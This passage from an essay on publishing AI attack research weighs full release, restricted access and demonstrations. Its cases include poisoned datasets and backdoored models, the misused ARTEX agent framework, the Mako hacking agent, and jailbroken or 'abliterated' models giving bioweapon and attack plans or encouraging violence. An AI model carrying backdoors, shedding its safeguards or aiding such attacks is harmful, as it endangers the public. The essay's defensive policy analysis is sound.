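- Making people request access would not give meaningful protection, because the attack is so simple.

The argument from simplicity matters most, because the other two would apply to almost any paper about an attack. It is convincing for the datasets, which train a model to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. A real attacker would probably want to promote something else, and would need the scripts more than the data. A coding assistant could probably write those scripts from the paper.

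There is still a risk that somebody will copy the poisoned answers into another collection without their label. The researchers marked each dataset as poisoned, but only in the accompanying information. The individual answers look innocent, and the paper's results suggest that filters would not find them. The harm is likely to be small for a dataset that only makes a model favor Ronald Reagan, but it would be much larger for one that taught a model to write insecure code.

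Draganov and colleagues did not release their backdoored models, and they don't explain why. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. Their argument from simplicity would apply to the models too, because training one of the open-weight models took about an hour on a single high-end chip. Withholding the models barely slows an attacker, but it helps prevent accidents. A dataset does nothing until someone trains a model on it, whereas somebody might build a finished model into a product without reading the warning.

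Full release can also lead to harm. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026 in which several AI agents carry out an attack together. By late August, criminals and spies were using it, and some gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a system. ARTEX's author withdrew it in October. Because these were real intrusions, they are stronger evidence of harm than the forum discussions about HexStrike AI, but they don't show how many of the attackers would have succeeded with another tool.

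Defenders benefited from ARTEX as well. The honeypot researchers tested their decoys against a copy, which broke into 20 of 40 practice targets without the honeypot and none with it, although only 31 of the runs with the honeypot were valid. A scripted attacker could not have provided this evidence. But probably so few researchers needed ARTEX for such tests that its author could have vetted them. The owners of OpenClaw-style agents are far too numerous to vet, so the case for full release is much stronger for the OpenClaw tests than for ARTEX.

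### Publishing the method and keeping the tool

In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) describe changing their minds about an open release. Mako is an AI agent, built by the company LaunchSafe, that breaks into web applications. Narisetty and Kore had planned to publish the tools and the attack on each target along with the method. After Mako solved all 104 exercises in a public collection, at an average cost of about $4.61 each, they decided to publish the architecture, the results and how they verified them, and to withhold the attack code, the steps for each target and the source code of the tools.

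Narisetty and Kore argue that most websites are protected less by the secrecy of their flaws than by the skill needed to find a flaw, exploit it and confirm the result. Mako does that work automatically, so publishing it would make the skill available to everyone. It runs on commercially available Gemini models, and Narisetty and Kore attribute its results mainly to its library of about 180 tools rather than to the models' reasoning. If they are right, the tools are the part to withhold.

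The main reply is that attackers may already have something almost as good. The paper lists three other systems that solved 96–97% of the same exercises and cites public GitHub pages for all three. One of those pages is a collection of records of how AI agents solved such challenges. On these exercises, at least, Mako would add little to what attackers can already do.

It could be larger on real websites, but the exercises don't show that. The team built or improved about 50 tools during the campaign, so the perfect score partly reflects work on those targets. Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some tools contain knowledge of specific applications, and they leave unfamiliar applications to future work. Outsiders can't test this either, because they would need the withheld tools.

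LaunchSafe also has a commercial reason for secrecy. The paper calls Mako the company's "proprietary core technology" and offers qualified partners and investors a private examination under a non-disclosure agreement. The concern about misuse may be sincere, but a company would normally keep its main product private even if it were harmless. The decision to keep Mako private is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it would be if secrecy went against the company's commercial interests.

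LaunchSafe could have released more without releasing an attack. Its checking program plants a new random code in each exercise and searches the application's replies for it, so the agent can't pass by claiming success. This program doesn't attack anything, and publishing it would let others inspect how the team counted its results.

The honeypot researchers are withholding much less. They promise to release 20 new practice targets, the software that runs the honeypot, the plans for the decoys and the results of each run of ARTEX. They will not release their working exploits or the attackers' full transcripts and command logs, because these contain complete attacks. Other researchers can test the honeypot with their own attacking agent, so they don't need the withheld material. Every flaw in the study was already public and had a fix, so a capable agent could probably rebuild many of the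 exploits. Publishing them would still save attackers effort, and it would give defenders little.

Readers lose some ability to check the study. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and that count depends on someone's interpretation of its reports, made in a single pass with a language model's help. The researchers promise to release the resulting labels, but readers won't be able to check them against the reports. Publishing the relevant passages with the commands removed would partly solve this.

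Releasing a defence also carries a risk, because attackers can study it. For example, the honeypot delays its fake answers by 2–4 seconds, and an attacker who knows this could use the delay to recognise a decoy. The paper already mentions the delay and operators can change it, so releasing the code probably adds little risk. The software was still not public in November 2026, so nobody can yet judge the release.

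### Giving the full artifact to selected people

Restricted access is suitable when a few identifiable people, such as the owners of a system under threat, need the working tool itself. The Associated Press, citing a single unnamed official, reported that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Anthropic's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The official said the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. A demonstrator could not have found those flaws, because it would not have contained the systems or the model.

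The choice of recipients should depend on who needs the artifact. Government agencies that test their own systems can fix what they find. Mako's criteria instead favor partners and investors, who are the people most useful to the company but not necessarily those most at risk. A hospital with a vulnerable website or an academic who wants to check the 104 results might not qualify.

Even when the criteria are good, vetting takes time and tends to favour people with well-known employers. A recipient can also lose a copy, and a single leak may turn restricted access into full release. Researchers can reduce this risk by running the attack themselves on the recipient's system, with permission, and handing over only the results. This is practical only when there are few recipients.

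In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A demonstrator would be a poor compromise for a code-breaking method. A toy version that breaks a very short key often uses the same algorithm as one that breaks a full-length key, so publishing the toy could reveal the whole idea. In the email example, by contrast, the group can remove the persuasive wording and still show how the test works. Replacing the cryptography in some devices also takes years, so delaying publication is more valuable than it would be for a flaw that vendors can fix in a week.

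The best argument against restricting access is that the findings may not stay secret, as Google found with its quantum circuits. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third group could too. Meanwhile, the operators of affected systems can't assess a weakness they don't know about. Restricted access therefore gains time, and it is only worthwhile if the people who received the findings use that time to prepare a replacement.

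### Showing the attack without handing it over

Officials who have to decide whether a danger is real may need to see an attack demonstrated, but they have no reason to keep a copy of it. CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI through live software, shows its demonstrations to selected audiences and makes "scalable versions" available to the public.

CivAI has not released one of its apps to the public. According to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, the app got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give what appeared to be detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The user could click a button to have any step explained. CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. A co-founder, Lucas Hansen, had earlier shown a journalist a similar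 demonstration with Claude 4.0 Sonnet. Hansen said CivAI kept it private to avoid inspiring anyone to do harm, according to *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025).

Senior staff at one congressional office said that lobbyists from a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this kind of behaviour. An offline demonstrator would not have answered the officials' question, because only a demonstration with a real model could contradict that claim.

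A Google spokesperson told TIME that "because we aren't able to review the research, we cannot verify its accuracy". The spokesperson added that an expert in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats should assess the prompts and answers. Siddharth Hiregowdara, CivAI's other co-founder, said that independent experts in biology and virology had reviewed the outputs and confirmed that the steps were "by and large correct".

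This reply is helpful but doesn't fully meet the objection. The demonstration supports three claims, and the evidence for each is different:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards failed | The model answered on screen | Anyone in the room |
| The instructions were mostly correct | Experts reviewed them for CivAI | Only people with access to the outputs |
| The instructions would help a novice to succeed | A trial with novices, or an expert assessment of how much the model helps | The people who run the trial or assessment |

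The TIME reporter could not tell whether the instructions would work, and most officials could not either. Anthropic assessed how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help novices and found that it did not reach the company's threshold for danger. Hansen also told Gross that making the virus would still require laboratory equipment, rare materials and many difficult steps.

CivAI could address most of Google's objection without releasing the app. It could send Google the prompts and outputs in confidence, so that the company's specialists could assess the answers and its engineers could fix the safeguards. For officials, it could hide the dangerous details and have an independent expert explain what the model got right. Officials would lose little, since they can't judge those details.

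Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared some chatbot conversations with The New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share. Disclosure through a newspaper reaches a much larger audience than a private meeting, and journalists can ask other experts about the material they receive. But the public still has to trust Esvelt's description of the conversations he withheld.

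### The demonstrations for Congress

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried unrestricted AI models. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes the closed-door session, which was open to all members. The committee ran it with NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that works with the Department of Homeland Security. The organisers used several American and foreign models but concealed the models' names.

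NCITE also gave reporters some of its research. It had asked two models for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington and harm as many people as possible. The model with its safeguards intact refused, while the "abliterated" model, which had been modified to remove its refusals, gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

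Letting members ask their own questions was a good choice because, in a prepared presentation, the audience can't tell whether the presenter tried one prompt or a thousand. If a member's own question works at the first attempt, the organisers are much less likely to have picked out a rare failure. Comparing the two models was also useful because it showed what difference the safeguards made.

The session was weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are. Garbarino said the answer suggested ways and places to find a member, but a fast, specific answer may be wrong or no better than a web search. Including a search engine in the comparison would have helped show whether the model's answer was any better.

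Concealing the tools' names probably did little to protect the public. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". Naming the tools would have given them some publicity, but it would also have let independent researchers repeat the tests. The organisers could have given the names to a few such researchers in confidence.

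The committee held a larger event on 1 September 2026. NCITE (2026) describes a congressional staffer who had used a chatbot to plan violence and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot answered, "Yes, you should." Another staffer called it "a real wake-up call".

The exchange shows that the model would encourage violence, which is a safety problem. It doesn't show whether the plan would have worked, but the shock may make people more inclined to believe it would. Organisers can guard against this by telling the audience beforehand what the demonstration can prove and giving them a written summary of the tests, including the failures.

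### A decision procedure

Researchers can usually choose by asking who needs the artifact, what those people couldn't learn from a demonstrator, and how much full release would help an attacker. It helps to ask in this order because the first two questions take an afternoon to answer, while the third can take weeks of measurement.

1. Divide the project into parts, such as code, prompts, data, trained models and transcripts. The best choice may be different for each.
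2. For each part, write down who outside the team needs it and what they would do with it. If nobody does, keep it.
3. Ask what those people would fail to learn from a demonstrator. If they would miss nothing important, publish the demonstrator and stop.
4. Estimate the extra harm from publishing the part, given the paper and the tools that are already public. If it is clearly smaller than the benefit to defenders, publish the part.
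5. If the extra harm is too large, ask whether the team can identify and vet the people who need the part. Give restricted access to those who have to use it, and a private demonstration to those who only have to see it work.
6. If vetting is impossible, withhold the part, say so in the paper, and set a date to reconsider.

Step 4 depends on the damage as well as the uplift. A rough estimate is:

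extra harm = number of people who would try × marginal uplift × average harm from each success

Suppose 200 people with the email group's paper would each spend two days trying to build the attack. In the invented trial, the original tool raised the success rate by 60 percentage points and the demonstrator raised it by 5, so releasing the tool would lead to about 120 extra successful attackers and releasing the demonstrator to about 10. If each extra attacker read one person's private messages, the difference in harm would be serious but limited. If the artifact instead helped people make a pathogen, one extra success could outweigh every benefit of publishing, so even a tiny increase in the success rate would be a good reason to withhold it.

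These numbers will usually be guesses. When an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the team should start with the more restrictive choice.

The table applies the procedure to the cases above. The estimates of uplift are judgments rather than measurements.

| Artifact | Who needs it | What a demonstrator would fail to show | Uplift from full release | Choice that seems best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
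| Attack tests from Pirch and colleagues | Owners of OpenClaw-style agents | Whether their own agent is vulnerable | Small, given the paper | Full release |
| Poisoned data from Draganov and colleagues | Researchers who design defences | Whether a defence removes this poison | Small | Full release, clearly labelled |
| Backdoored models from Draganov and colleagues | Researchers who audit models | Whether an audit finds the hidden behaviour | Small, but with a risk of accidents | Restricted access |
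| Mako's tools | Website owners and independent testers | Whether Mako works on unfamiliar websites | Unknown | Restricted access, starting with independent testers |
| Exploits and transcripts from the honeypot study | Researchers who check the results | Whether the team interpreted the reports correctly | Moderate | Restricted access |
| CivAI's app | Officials and the models' makers | Whether real models give such answers | Possibly small, but with extreme harm | Private demonstration, with the outputs sent to the makers |
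| The cryptographic findings | People who can repair or replace the affected systems | Little, but it could reveal the method | Large | Restricted access |

The email group would use several of these options at once. It would publish the demonstrator for students and other researchers who want to understand the test. It would give the ten best instructions to the makers of email assistants, who need them to fix their products and are few enough to contact individually. A legislator who doubts the problem is real can watch the group send one instruction to a commercial assistant connected to a test mailbox. Small businesses that want to test their own assistants are the hardest to serve, because there are too many to vet and the demonstrator can't show whether they are at risk. The group could offer to run the test for them until the makers have fixed the weakness, and then publish the instructions.
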